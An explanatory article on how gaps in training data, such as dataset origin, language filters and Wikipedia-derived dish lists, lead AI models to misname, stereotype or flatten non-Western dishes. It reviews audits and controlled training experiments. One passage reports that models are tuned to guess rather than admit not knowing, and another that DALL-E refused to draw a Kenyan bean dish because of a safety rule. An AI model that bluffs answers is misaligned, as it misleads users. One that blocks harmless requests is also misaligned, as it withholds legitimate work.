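# Non-Western food in AI training data: how gaps in the data affect what models recognise, say and draw

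## What the claim is and why food is used to test it

Artificial intelligence models that write text, name the contents of photographs or draw pictures learn mainly from pretraining data, which consists of very large bodies of text and captioned images, mostly from the web. The web has far more material about some places than others. When people ask these models about dishes from places with little coverage, the models often name the wrong dish, give a clichéd answer or picture, or mix several dishes together. A common explanation is that the data has gaps. Tẹjúmádé Àfọ̀njá, a computer scientist at the German research centre CISPA who worked on a study of AI-generated food pictures, says that many models train on internet data, so they overlook regions whose food is missing from the internet (Koltermann, 2025, *World Wide Dishes*).

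Written out in full, the explanation is a chain of four links.

1. The people and institutions that build datasets sit in a small number of places, and they draw on sources that are easy to reach from there.
2. Their collections therefore hold little about the dishes of other places, or hold poor material about them.
3. Filters, the rules or models that discard part of a collection before training, remove more of that little.
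4. The model that learns from the remainder gets those dishes wrong or portrays them badly.

Each link needs its own evidence. Researchers study the builders and their collections by auditing datasets, tracing who made them and counting the languages, countries and dishes they contain. An audit can show that a dataset holds almost nothing about Cameroonian food, but not that this gap makes a model perform badly.

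Researchers can measure how much data filtering removes. Some versions of Stable Diffusion, a widely used text-to-image model (one that draws a picture from a written prompt), learned from 2.3 billion web images with English captions. The parent collection, LAION-5B, holds 5.85 billion images, according to *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?* (Verma, Rassin and colleagues, 2024). The English-only rule therefore left out about three images in five. These counts don't show whether the filter harms the model, and the cleanest way to find out is to train two models that differ only in the filter.

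Researchers examine a model's outputs through recognition tests, reviews by people from the place concerned, automatic scores for generated pictures, and studies of recipes and food apps. *Position* (2026), a paper on the science of training, argues that evaluation alone does not explain where in the pipeline cultural failures arise, and calls for causal studies that connect training choices to results. Tracing a model's answers back to its training text partly meets this need, but it usually shows only a correlation between the data and the model's behaviour.

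### How models learn, and what happens to rare dishes

A language model learns by predicting the next word of a passage, then adjusting its internal numbers to make the word that actually follows more probable. After enough adjustments, it can estimate how likely any stretch of text is, and it completes a sentence about a dish with words it estimates are likely. It has a great many sentences about pizza to learn from, but almost nothing for a dish that its training data mentions only once or twice.

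In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) calculated a minimum rate for the resulting errors. They argue that producing true statements is at least as hard as telling true statements from false ones, so a model that cannot tell them apart will sometimes produce false ones. For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, the error rate after pretraining should be at least the share of those facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, the model should invent answers for at least 20% of birthdays.

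Many facts about dishes, like people's birthdays, can't be worked out from other information. An English speaker who has never seen tomato soup can guess what it looks like from its name, but can't tell from the word "amala" that the dish is a smooth, stiff dough, usually made of yam flour. A model needs to have seen that fact in its training data, preferably more than once. Kalai and colleagues also explain why a model guesses when it hasn't: most tests give a point for a correct answer and nothing for "I don't know", so developers who tune models to score well end up rewarding guesses.

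A dish's rarity in the training data explains why a model gets it wrong, but not why the wrong answer is so often a familiar dish. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) propose a mechanism in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*. When two sets of statements differ in only a word or two and one set is much more common, a model may overlook the distinguishing word and give the common answer to both. For example, when asked for a famous singer in North Korea, one model named the politician Kim Jong Un, because "North Korea" outweighed "singer".

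To measure the effect they trained models from scratch on artificial data in which the common set outnumbered the rare one by ratios from 2:1 to 100:1. They then compared how often the rare prompt drew the common answer with how often the common prompt did. This relative rate, R, followed

R = α log(P / P_c),

where P is the ratio of common to rare statements and α and P_c are constants. A move from 2:1 to 10:1 therefore does as much damage as a move from 10:1 to 50:1. The effect also grew as the distinguishing words became a smaller part of the sentence, and it appeared even though the training data contained no false statements. Applied to food, the result suggests that in a request for "a traditional bean stew from Benin", the single word "Benin" may lose out to everything the model has read about bean stews. Larger models overshadowed more, not less, but the largest in these experiments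 had 13 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), which is small by current standards, and whether the trend continues in the leading models of 2026 is an open question.

Vision-language models, which take images and text together, are often trained with a contrastive method. OpenAI's *CLIP* announcement describes the best-known version, in which the model receives an image and must pick the text that accompanied it on the web from 32,768 randomly sampled snippets. To label a new image, the model picks the most likely match from a list of candidate captions, such as "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat". OpenAI reported that CLIP was weak on fine distinctions, such as those between flower species or aircraft variants.

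This weakness is unsurprising given the design of the task. Nearly all the wrong snippets concern cars, weddings, shoes and so on, and a model that has learned only "stew" can reject them. It has to learn the difference between two stews only when captions for both turn up together, which hardly ever happens if one of them is rare. Most things are rare in web data, a pattern known as a long tail. *The Neglected Tails in Vision-Language Models* (Parashar, Lin and colleagues, 2024) confirmed this for the LAION collections. It also examined the data behind MetaCLIP, a similar model whose builders tried to gather equal numbers of images for 500,000 search phrases. They allowed up to 20,000 images per phrase, but the average was about 1,200 and more than half the phrases had fewer than 50, because the web did not hold enough images.

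Diffusion is still the dominant method for text-to-image models, according to *Latent Reasoning in Continuous Space for Unified Multimodal Models* (2026). In training, developers add random noise to captioned images and the model learns to remove it, using the caption as a guide. To draw, the model starts from pure noise and removes it step by step until a picture fits the prompt. Some newer systems instead predict an image piece by piece, much as a language model predicts words, and OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) describes an image generator built into a general-purpose model. All of these systems still need training images of the thing they are asked to draw.

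Verma and colleagues estimated that Stable Diffusion needs roughly 200 to 600 training images of a person or an art style before it can imitate them recognisably. They put the cost of testing this by training new models at about $10 million for a single concept, so they instead compared people and styles that already appeared in the training data at different frequencies. This method assumes that one face is about as easy to learn as another. The figure may not apply to food, since a bowl of porridge may be easier to learn than a face, or harder to tell from similar dishes. Captions are also unreliable evidence of what an image shows: only about 60% of the images whose captions named a person or style actually showed it. A model that has seen too few pictures of a dish can still use the rest of the prompt, and words like "food" and "Nigeria" are enough for it to produce a convincing picture,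 though not necessarily of that dish.

Several commercial systems pass the user's prompt through a language model that rewrites it before the image is generated. In *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems*, Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues (2026) fed original and rewritten prompts to two open image models that lack this step, held everything else constant, and concluded that the rewriting itself causes stereotyping. Food was not among their 14 subjects, and the image comparison covered only English prompts for four countries. Still, a clichéd picture from a commercial product may result from the rewriting rather than the image data. The rewriter learned from web text, so training data could still be the root cause, but it would be that text rather than the captioned images that auditors usually inspect.

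### Error, stereotype and flattening

Complaints about AI and food treat at least three separate faults as one. *The World Wide Recipe* (Magomere, Ishida and colleagues, 2024) gives examples of each. It is the study behind World Wide Dishes, a collection of dishes that volunteers described from their own lives.

When a model makes a mistake about food, the result is the wrong dish. For example, Nigerian and Kenyan reviewers saw DALL-E 2, an early OpenAI image model, draw a soup, stew or curry for dishes that are none of these.

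Here, "stereotype" means only the right dish in a clichéd setting. For example, DALL-E 3 repeatedly drew food from Cameroon and Nigeria in rough clay bowls, although the contributors' own photographs showed other tableware.

Flattening is the loss of distinctions. Adalu, úkwà and akìdì are three separate dishes of a type Nigerians call pottage. WorldCuisines, a dataset drawn from Wikipedia and its sister sites, has one entry for "pottage", which it assigns to many countries and illustrates with a potato pottage with truffle. It has ten entries for Italian stuffed pasta. The distinctions between the Nigerian dishes were lost when the data was collected, before any model used it.

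Some researchers use these terms differently. Urman and colleagues define flattening as any narrow representation of a culture, and stereotyping as the subtype in which that representation is also a recognisable trope. *Risks of Cultural Erasure in Large Language Models* (Qadri, Davani and colleagues, 2025) splits erasure into omission, where a culture does not appear at all, and simplification, where it appears in only one dimension. *Against 'softmaxing' culture* (Mwesigwa, 2025) describes the process as averaging rich differences into generic expressions.

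Researchers distinguish a capability gap, which is a difference in accuracy between groups of items, from representational bias, which is a pattern in how a group or its things appear, whether or not each item is correct. The distinction matters because the two faults need different tests and may have different causes. One picture can prove an error, but it takes many to show that a clay bowl is a stereotype, since some dishes do belong in clay. Too few training examples would produce errors, whereas a stereotype can persist however many examples there are if most of them are tourist photographs.

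### Food as a stand-in for culture

Researchers can't measure culture directly, so they use a proxy, something countable that stands in for it. *Back to the Communities* (2025) sorts the usual proxies into three groups: demographic, such as nationality; material, such as food and clothing; and non-material, such as festivals.

Food is a good subject for these tests. Every society has it, which is why Àfọ̀njá calls it a universal language. Dishes have names that researchers can search for in training text, and pictures that they can show to a model. Dishes also differ within countries as well as between them, so a test can be as detailed as its makers' knowledge allows. Answers about dishes are easier to check than answers about values. *Does Mapo Tofu Contain Coffee?* (Zhou, Karidi and colleagues, 2024), for example, tests language models using ingredient lists from Wikidata, a free database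 that volunteers edit. Food also matters to people. Magomere and colleagues point out that migrants carry their cooking with them and hold on to it in times of unrest, and that UNESCO's convention on intangible heritage covers foods and their rituals.

One drawback of using food as a test is that some dishes have no single country of origin. Several West African countries claim jollof rice, for example, so it doesn't suit a test that needs one correct country. Zhou and colleagues excluded every dish with more than one country of origin. This makes scoring simpler, but it removes the shared and migrated dishes that make up much of what people eat.

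Recipes vary too. Wikidata lists cheese as an ingredient of frico, an Italian dish, and Zhou and colleagues note that a model could name mozzarella or feta and be right. The reference lists are also short, averaging about two ingredients per dish, so a model can lose marks for a correct ingredient that nobody entered. The team therefore added human judges, who could accept substitutes and traditional ingredients missing from the lists.

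Names cause the most trouble. Chinese speakers may call beef bourguignon by a literal translation, or simply "red wine stewed beef", which doesn't show that the dish is French. Dish names are hard to match by computer when they come from languages with several spellings or unfamiliar accents, and Magomere and colleagues say they could not always tell a variant spelling from a different dish. Variation in names also makes counts unreliable. Parashar and colleagues found that "ATM" is ten times as frequent in LAION as "cash machine", so a researcher who searched for only one name would badly misjudge how often the machine appears. A name can also resemble an unrelated word in another language. DALL-E would not generate a picture of maharagwe ya nazi, Kenyan and Tanzanian beans in coconut milk, apparently because of how the last word reads in English. More training pictures would not fix this,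 because the fault is in a safety rule.

These problems affect some dishes more than others. A thinly documented dish is likely to have a sparser reference list and less consistent spelling, so a careless test will tend to exaggerate how badly models handle it, and a careless count will exaggerate how rare it is.

### The limits of "Western"

"Western" usually means western Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand, and "non-Western" means everywhere else, which puts Japan and Chad in one group. Coverage does not closely follow this division. Qadri and colleagues asked a language model which city to visit for art, museums and other interests, and collected 280 answers. Cities in eastern Asia and western Europe each appeared in 41% of the answers. Cities in eastern Europe and south-eastern Asia each appeared in 8%, while those in northern Africa appeared in 3%, as did those in Australia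 and New Zealand combined.

Models do not always score higher on Western food. In Zhou and colleagues' English-language ingredient test, the average score across eight models was 22.2 for Indian dishes, 22.0 for American dishes, and about 14 for both Italian and Japanese dishes. Zhou and colleagues note that English is an official language in India and widely used in the United States. The language of the web may matter more here than whether a cuisine is Western.

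The data has gaps for rich countries too. London accounted for every northern European city in Qadri and colleagues' sample, and Paris for 94% of the western European ones. A speciality of one Alpine valley could be as scarce in a dataset as a Nigerian pottage. American reviewers of the World Wide Dishes pictures judged that only 42% of Stable Diffusion's images of American dishes showed the correct food.

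Whether a country is under-represented also depends on the basis for comparison. A country may have few pictures for its population but plenty for its number of internet users, and the two comparisons support different complaints. Magomere and colleagues compared WorldCuisines, a web-based dataset, with their own collection and found that WorldCuisines drew more heavily on countries with greater internet access. Internet access varies among "non-Western" countries as well as between them and the West.

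## Who builds datasets and where their contents come from

The widest survey of who builds AI datasets comes from the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of volunteer researchers who trace public datasets back to their makers. *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video* (Longpre, Singh and colleagues, 2024) covers 3,916 datasets from 1990 to 2024 and identifies 659 organisations behind them, with headquarters in 67 countries. Organisations in Africa and South America account for less than 0.2% of the material in each medium, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words) for text and in hours for speech and video. North American and European organisations account for 93% of the text, 61% of the speech and 60% of the video. Asia's share of speech is 39%, but most of that comes from one collection.

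The audit's text portion covers only post-training datasets, which developers use to tune a model that has already learned from web text, and the audit leaves out still images. It therefore doesn't measure the pretraining data that would contain text about amala or pictures of it. The audit also treats the organisation that released a dataset as its creator, regardless of who wrote the material, so a million Nigerian recipes packaged by a Californian laboratory would count as American. Much of the material comes from a few sources. Encyclopaedias, mainly Wikipedia, supplied more than 1 trillion of the 2.1 trillion text tokens, and YouTube supplied about 70% of the speech and video.

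Longpre and colleagues measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for inequality of income. To calculate it, take every pair of countries, find the difference between their amounts of data, average these differences, and divide by twice the average amount per country:

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²x̄),

where xᵢ is the amount from country i, n is the number of countries and x̄ is the mean. If all countries produce the same amount, G is 0. If one country produces everything, G is close to 1. For the creators of text datasets it was 0.92, for speech 0.86 and for video 0.74.

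The number of countries with at least one dataset creator has risen steadily since 2013, but the Gini coefficients have not changed significantly. Both can happen at once. For example, if one of ten countries has made 90 datasets, another has made 10 and the rest have made none, the Gini coefficient is 0.88. If the first two countries' totals later rise to 180 and 12, and the other eight have made one each, all ten countries contribute but the coefficient only falls to 0.84.

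Longpre and colleagues call the rising number of countries an "illusion of progress". That seems too harsh, because whether the increase helps depends on how models fail. If a model must train on a few hundred pictures of a dish before it can draw it, a country's first datasets are a real gain, however many the United States has. But if common dishes crowd out rare ones, as in the overshadowing experiments of Zhang and colleagues, their ratio in the data matters and little has improved.

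An organisation's data may also be about places other than where it is based. *AtlasNLP* (Nwatu, Amare and colleagues, 2026) recorded where the producers were based and which places the data was about for 13,462 datasets described in the ACL Anthology, a large archive of research papers on language processing. The share of datasets about a country that had at least one producer based there was 75% for China, 60% for the United States and 54% for India, but 22% for Nigeria (8 of 37 datasets) and 11% for Egypt (6 of 55). For 39 of the 62 countries with enough data to compare, most datasets about the country had no producer there.

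This is fairly good evidence that outsiders often decide what to record about a place. However, Nwatu and colleagues located producers by their employers, so a Nigerian researcher at an American university counts as American. They also found explicit evidence of which country a dataset represents for only 18% of the records. Most of the rest give at most a language, and a dataset in English or Spanish could be about any of dozens of countries.

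### Where the pictures come from

Shankar, Halpern and colleagues (2017), in *No Classification without Representation*, did an early audit of the contents of ImageNet and Open Images, two free image collections that many researchers used to train image classifiers. They used web addresses and surrounding text to work out the country for about 2 million of the 9 million pictures in Open Images, and for a smaller share of ImageNet. The United States accounted for about 32% of the located pictures in Open Images and 45% in ImageNet, while China and India accounted for 1% to 2% each. The remaining pictures may come from a different mix of countries, but the mix would have to be very different to close a gap this wide.

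Both collections drew on Flickr, a photo-sharing website. In *Flickr Africa*, Naggita, LaChance and Xiang (2023) searched the site directly for 54 African countries by name and kept the pictures that had map coordinates. They did the same for four European countries, each matched with an African country of similar population. Switzerland and Sierra Leone both have between 8 and 9 million people, but Switzerland had 129,518 pictures with coordinates and Sierra Leone had 7,303, about an eighteenth as many.

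They also checked where the photographers said they lived. Foreigners took about 4.3 pictures of Sierra Leone for every one by a local. Naggita and colleagues report that locals took most of the pictures of the European countries, but their sample of 2,000 pictures per country is heavily skewed towards the site's early years. In the full collection, foreigners took most of the Swiss pictures too, about 1.4 for every one by a local. The difference is therefore one of degree, and part of it may be an artefact, because a Sierra Leonean who lives in London and photographs a family meal back home counts as a foreigner.

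It is also unclear how much the photographer's origin affects what the pictures show. Paid annotators labelled 16,000 of them for six features, including whether they were taken indoors, and the African and European pictures were similar on most features. About 90% of each group showed public places. These labels are too coarse to distinguish a hotel buffet from a family supper, but they suggest that Flickr is a poor source of pictures of home cooking from anywhere, and that a country with an eighteenth of the pictures will have very few.

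Searching by country name also returned pictures from the wrong places. Of the pictures with a known location that Flickr returned for "Chad", 55% came from the United States and only 5% from Chad, presumably because Chad is also a man's name. A search for "Guinea" mostly returned pictures from other countries, especially Papua New Guinea. Anyone who builds a food dataset by searching for dish names faces the same problem.

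Newer image models learn from far larger collections of captioned pictures, most of which have no reliable coordinates, so auditors look for place names in the captions. In *Where Do Images Come From?*, Basu, Bahl and colleagues (2026) took up to a million English captions for each of 20 everyday subjects, such as houses, kitchens and wedding dresses, from each of three collections, including Re-LAION, a cleaned version of LAION. They used a language model to find place names and match them to countries, and a classifier to remove pictures that didn't show the subject. Of the captions with a known country, 48.0% were linked to the United States, the United Kingdom or Canada, 3.8% to African countries and 1.8% to South American countries.

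A country's share closely followed the size of its economy, with a rank correlation of 0.82 (1 would mean the two rankings were identical). In Re-LAION, the correlation with population was only 0.26. Basu and colleagues also compared the shares with real-world counts, such as the number of houses or hotels in each country. On average, about a third of countries had less than two-thirds of the share these counts would give them, and another third had more than one and a half times that share.

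More than half of the captions, and over 80% of those for kitchens, named no place. A model can learn from a picture of a Lagos kitchen captioned "our new kitchen", but an auditor can't count it as Nigerian. Basu and colleagues also left out food because it takes different forms in different cultures. The 3.8% is therefore not an estimate of Africa's share of food pictures, which could be higher or lower.

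Language explains part of the imbalance. South America's share rose from 1.8% in English captions to 26.4% in Spanish ones. Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?*, found a similar shift in a collection of pictures and text from Wikipedia. Among entries linked to a location, the United States accounted for 20.0% in English but 8.5% in an even mix of French, German, Spanish and Japanese. The ten largest economies still accounted for more than half of that mix. Adding a language mostly increases the share of countries where it is spoken, so adding those four would do little to increase Kenya's.

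The audits agree on the broad pattern but not always on the details. Nayeem and Rafiei searched the captions of five collections for names of countries, nationalities and major cities, and found the United States first in four of them. In the fifth, CC12M, Iceland came first with 10.2%. Basu and colleagues, who also audited CC12M, found the United States and the United Kingdom at the top. Their captions covered only 20 subjects and they used a language model to interpret the place names, so either difference could explain the disagreement. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) reports a count of country names alone, in which the United States came only third, though Africa, South America and Southeast Asia still had few pictures for their populations. Because rankings depend so much on the method, a finding that Africa has a small share is much safer than an exact rank for any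 one country.

### Datasets of food

Specialised food datasets are much smaller, and their builders usually start from one convenient website, which largely determines the cuisines covered. *RecipeGen* (2025) compares three collections of illustrated recipes. The two from wikiHow and YouTube cover Western food but not Chinese food. The third, from the Chinese recipe site Douguo, has 56 search terms for Chinese food, 37 for Western food and 64 that belong to both.

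Datasets for estimating nutrition from photographs show the same split. *NutriVision* (2026) describes a system trained only on Nutrition5k, whose plates are Western, and contrasts that dataset with OmniFood8k, which is mostly Chinese. NutriVision's developers declined to claim that the system would work across cuisines. China has its own dataset builders and websites, which is another reason to be careful with "non-Western" as a category.

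There is far less data on African food. In their overview of existing datasets, Magomere and colleagues list Food-101, with about 101,000 items, and Recipe1M+, a set of recipes and pictures scraped from the web, with more than 13.7 million. Each is in a single language. By comparison, African Foods has 1,754 images from Ghana and Cameroon, and CHOWNET, a Nigerian dataset, has 118 entries.

A fairer comparison for the African datasets is with others that specialise in one country. *Lightweight DeepLabv3+ for Semantic Food Segmentation* lists several in which people outlined each food item by hand, a slow process. The table shows the paper's figures beside those for African food.

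| Dataset | Food | Images |
|---|---|---|
| UECFoodPixComplete | Japanese | 10,000 |
| African Foods | Ghanaian and Cameroonian | 1,754 |
| MyFood | Brazilian | 1,250 |
| CamerFood10 | Cameroonian | 1,241 |
| UNIMIB2016 | Italian | 1,027 |

The Italian dataset has the fewest images of the five, so a low number of images isn't by itself a sign of neglect. But it covers 73 kinds of food, while African Foods covers only three dishes, according to Magomere and colleagues.

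CamerFood10, a dataset of Cameroonian food, contains only about 2.5% of the pictures collected for it. According to *mid-DeepLabv3+*, its builders listed the 42 most consumed foods in Cameroon and gathered about 50,000 pictures from search engines and social media. Removing duplicates, blurred or small pictures and pictures of other things left 3,067. They then dropped foods with very few pictures, which left 1,241. There is no comparable figure for a European cuisine, and a careless search for European dishes might lose nearly as large a share.

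Few developers have used the existing African food data. Of the food-recognition apps covered in *Mobile Computer Vision-Based Applications for Food Recognition and Volume and Calorific Estimation*, one used African food (from Ghana) and two used Latin American food (from Brazil and Peru).

Wikipedia influences food datasets even when the recipes come from elsewhere. *Mitigating Cross-modal Representation Bias for Multicultural Image-to-Recipe Retrieval* (2025) describes a collection of about 105,000 recipes with pictures from Cookpad, a recipe-sharing site. The builders found these by searching for dish titles listed on Wikipedia. This gave them 310 titles for Indonesia, 182 for Thailand and only 70 for India, which has about five times as many people as Indonesia. The final collection was less uneven, with 24,766 Indonesian recipes and 16,601 Indian ones, because searches for each Indian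 title found more recipes. But an Indian dish not on the list could be included only by accident, however many Cookpad users had posted it.

### Two lists of dishes compared

*WORLDCUISINES* (Winata, Hudi and colleagues, 2024), a collection for testing vision-language models, depends on Wikipedia even more directly. Its 2,414 dishes come from Wikipedia's lists of dishes, and its images come from Wikimedia Commons, Wikipedia's sister site. Magomere and colleagues searched this list for the names and alternative names of the 765 dishes in World Wide Dishes, ignoring capital letters and counting a match when one name appeared inside another. They found no match for 462 dishes, or 60%. Later in the same paper, they say "at least 415" dishes are missing from comparable web-derived datasets, without explaining the difference.

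Magomere and colleagues infer that more than half of their dishes are probably missing from the web data that models learn from, reasoning that Wikipedia is an important part of that data. The comparison with WorldCuisines supports a narrower conclusion, because a dish could be missing from WorldCuisines but present in a model's training data for several reasons.

The count of 462 missing dishes may be too high because a dish spelled with accents in one list and without them in the other may count as missing. Matching parts of names can cause the opposite error. For example, a search for "eru", a Cameroonian soup, would find it inside the word "Peruvian". Eru is in WorldCuisines, so that match didn't affect the count, but other short names could produce false matches and make 462 too low. Spelling variants are probably the more common problem for dishes from languages with unsettled spelling.

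Rules for inclusion also affect what a dataset contains. Winata and colleagues accepted a dish only if it had its own Wikipedia page, and they left out dishes they judged too generic, such as ice cream. A dish described only in two paragraphs of a Wikipedia article on Kenyan cuisine would therefore not qualify, although those paragraphs would be in the training data of a language model trained on Wikipedia.

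The inference is weakest in moving from Wikipedia to the rest of the web. Re-LAION and DataComp come from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, which can include food blogs, restaurant menus and recipe sites. World Wide Dishes contains some evidence, since its form invited contributors to link to an online recipe. Any dish with a working link is on the web, even if Wikipedia has no page for it. A better test would be to search for the 462 names, in all their known spellings, in a crawl that developers have used for training.

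The 60% figure also depends on who contributed. Magomere and colleagues recruited largely through their own networks, including Masakhane, a community of African language researchers, and sought dishes from places with little coverage. Nigeria, Kenya, Algeria and South Africa each have more than 80 dishes in the collection, while Italy has 6, France 5, and Thailand and Peru 1 each. If most contributors had been Italian, many more of their dishes would probably have had a match. The figure is good evidence that people can quickly name hundreds of dishes that a careful team working from Wikipedia did not list, but it is not an estimate of how many of the world's dishes are missing from Wikipedia.

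These objections weaken the total more than they weaken the contrast between one entry for pottage and ten for Italian stuffed pasta. A community ambassador (a local volunteer who helped run the project) confirmed that adalu, úkwà and akìdì are distinct dishes, so spelling doesn't explain the contrast. Pottage in Nigeria is a category, like soup, so its entry arguably breaks WorldCuisines' rule against generic entries. The rule that every dish needs its own page also favours cuisines whose variants already have pages. But Magomere and colleagues picked this example because it was striking. Showing a general pattern would require counting entries for many comparable categories across many countries.

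The WorldCuisines team included researchers at universities in Indonesia, Japan and South Korea, and one at the University of Lagos. It was much more international than the typical team in Longpre and colleagues' audit, but the dataset still grouped the Nigerian pottages under a single entry, so the builders' location alone does not explain the problem. The annotators compiled entries from Wikipedia pages, which already determined which dishes were listed separately, and had little chance to add a dish that had no page. A more diverse team probably helps most when it can also choose a different source.

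Two datasets can include the same dish but describe it in different amounts of detail, which a simple count of dishes doesn't show. For eru, a soup, WorldCuisines gives a country, a cuisine and a short description of the ingredients. World Wide Dishes adds the local language, what people drink with it, when they eat it, and the fact that Nigerians make a similar dish called afang.

### From missing data to model errors

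An audit alone can't show how a gap affects a model, but Shankar and colleagues also tested models trained on ImageNet and Open Images. They asked people in Hyderabad, India, to find pictures of bridegrooms from their own communities. Both models recognised these much less reliably than the standard test pictures, and the ImageNet model often labelled them as chain mail. The lack of Indian pictures in the training data could explain this, but they had no model trained on a balanced collection for comparison, so they couldn't rule out that the Hyderabad pictures were harder for some other reason. When they checked which part of each picture the model relied on, they found that it used the face rather than the clothes, which doesn't fit neatly with the explanation that the wedding outfits were unfamiliar.

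Basu and colleagues' results are even harder to explain by scarcity alone. They used a version of Stable Diffusion trained on LAION's English captions to draw each of their 20 subjects in many countries, then compared the results with real pictures from the data. The generated pictures looked fairly realistic but covered almost none of the real variety across continents, including North America, which had by far the most training pictures. The model also tended to draw Indian cars as old and dilapidated. The real pictures of Indian cars in the data showed a wide range, so an auditor who looked only at those pictures would have had no reason to expect this.

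## Experiments that change the training data

Researchers can test whether a gap in the data causes a model's errors by training the same model several times, changing only the data, and testing every version on the same pictures. If they also keep compute (the amount of calculation used in training) equal, any difference in scores comes from the data or from chance. These experiments are expensive. In most of them, researchers train contrastive models, which match pictures with captions as CLIP does, and test the models on household objects and landmarks instead of food.

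### Removing the English-only filter

Pouget, Beyer and colleagues (2024), in *No Filter*, tested the common rule that discards every picture without an English caption. The team, at Google DeepMind, started from Google's own collection of captioned web images and made three training sets:

1. English: only the pictures with English captions.
2. Global: pictures with captions in any language.
3. Translated global: the same pictures as the global set, but with English machine translations of all the other captions.

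The third set is included because a language filter changes both which pictures a model sees and the language in which it learns the names of things. A model might fail on Turkish pictures because it has seen too few of them, or because it learned the Turkish names and the test uses English ones. Translation removes the second problem without changing the pictures.

The model was SigLIP, a variant of CLIP that learns to classify each picture and caption as a match or a mismatch. Each version trained on 10 billion pairs. The team trained three versions on each training set, using different random seeds, which set the starting values of the model's internal numbers, to measure how much scores vary by chance.

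They used four zero-shot tests with pictures from many countries. Dollar Street has about 38,000 photographs of household items from 63 countries, each labelled with the household's monthly income. GeoDE has about 62,000 photographs of 40 types of everyday objects from six world regions. The third test covers 884 landmarks in 84 countries. For MaRVL, native speakers of Indonesian, Mandarin, Swahili, Tamil and Turkish chose the concepts and the pictures. They also used ImageNet, the field's standard test, which has 1,000 categories and pictures largely from the United States and Europe. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

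| Test | English | Global | Translated global |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landmarks | 43.8 | 46.2 | 49.5 |
| Dollar Street | 48.5 | 48.8 | 50.0 |
| GeoDE | 91.8 | 92.0 | 92.8 |
| MaRVL | 68.3 | 69.1 | 70.0 |
| ImageNet | 70.4 | 66.8 | 68.2 |

When the training data changed from English to translated global, landmark accuracy rose by 5.6 points and Dollar Street accuracy by 1.4, while ImageNet accuracy fell by 2.1. All the differences between the two sets of results are statistically significant. Only the filter changed, so this is good evidence that the filter itself does harm.

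The English model labelled the Milad Tower in Tehran as the CN Tower in Toronto, and São Paulo's cathedral as a basilica in Montreal, while the global model got both right. Pouget and colleagues picked these examples by hand, but the errors are the same kind that people report with food, where a model replaces a lesser-known thing with a well-known one.

Without translation, the global set improved recognition of household objects by only 0.3 points on Dollar Street and 0.2 on GeoDE, which is within the range of chance. Pouget and colleagues attribute this to the English labels in the tests, and they checked with geolocation, a task that uses no captions. Using only the part of each model that processes images, they gave a simple classifier ten GeoDE pictures from each country and had it guess where other pictures came from. The guesses were right 16.4% of the time for the English model and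 about 26% for both global models. So the global models had learned visual differences between countries that the English model had missed, whatever language their captions were in.

Removing the filter narrowed the gap between poor and rich homes by about a sixth. The English model correctly named 29.9% of the items in homes with less than $200 a month and 62.4% in the richest homes, a gap of 32.5 points. With translated global data, the gap was 27.4 points. The remaining gap may exist because the unfiltered web also has few pictures from poor homes, or because the items in those pictures are harder to make out. This experiment can't separate the two explanations.

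On MaRVL, accuracy improved for the Indonesian, Turkish and Mandarin concepts but stayed about the same for Tamil and Swahili, probably because the web has little in those two languages. In a later Google DeepMind collection with no language filter, Swahili accounted for 0.046% of the pages. Removing a filter only restores what somebody had already collected, so for Kenyan or Tanzanian food, who publishes and who collects may matter more than the filter.

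Developers can avoid most of the trade-off with ImageNet. Pouget and colleagues trained a model on translated global data for five-sixths of the run, then fine-tuned it (continued its training on a narrower set) on English data for the rest. Its ImageNet score of 70.3% matched the English-only model's, and its landmark score was 45.9%, which kept a little over a third of the landmark gain. The reverse order, English first and global last, gave 46.2% on landmarks but only 68.5% on ImageNet. Mixing the two sets from the start, with five parts English to one part global, did slightly better than either order, with 46.4% on landmarks and 70.3% on ImageNet. But a developer with a finished English model would have to start again, which would cost more than 12 times as much as a short round of fine-tuning.

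### Adding more pictures of everything

Another team at Google DeepMind tested whether more data alone would help. For *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025) gathered 100 billion pairs from the web without filtering for language or quality, then drew random samples of 1 billion and 10 billion from them. Every model trained on 100 billion pairs in total, so training repeated the 10-billion set about ten times and went through the full set once.

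Because the samples were random, each country's share stayed roughly the same and only the number of different pictures changed. This helps test whether models do worse on rare things because their share of the data is small or because there are too few examples of them, a question that dataset audits leave open. The table shows accuracy for the middle of three model sizes.

| Test | 1 billion pairs | 10 billion | 100 billion |
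|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 68.8 | 70.3 | 71.5 |
| Dollar Street: naming the item | 49.8 | 51.9 | 51.0 |
| Dollar Street: guessing the country | 36.4 | 35.9 | 41.7 |
| Landmarks | 49.6 | 53.6 | 54.3 |
| Finding a picture's Telugu caption | 3.9 | 23.3 | 30.3 |

When Wang and colleagues increased the training data from 10 billion to 100 billion image-text pairs, scores rose by 5.8 points on Dollar Street geolocation and by 1.2 points on ImageNet. The improvement was statistically significant across their cultural tests but not across the Western ones. They conclude that very large collections matter for cultural coverage, even though they barely change scores on standard tests.

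That is true of geolocation, but much less so of naming. The model's score for naming household items fell by a point, and its landmark score rose by less than a point. The largest model did a little better, gaining 1.2 points on household items and 1.3 on landmarks. This difference is important for food, because a model could learn to recognise from the plates and the tablecloth that a photograph comes from Nigeria without being able to name the food.

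The results for Telugu, a language of southern India, show most clearly what happens with rare data. Telugu accounts for 0.036% of the pages in the collection, which suggests about 360,000 pairs in the smallest set, 3.6 million in the middle one and 36 million in the largest. The model trained on the smallest set went through each pair about a hundred times and learned almost nothing. With the same share of Telugu but more varied examples, the model found the right caption for 30% of the pictures. A model can therefore learn from a small share of the data if that share contains enough different examples. This is in some tension with the overshadowing experiments of Zhang and colleagues, in which the ratio of common to rare statements determined the error rate, although those experiments tested language models and never varied the amount of data on this scale.

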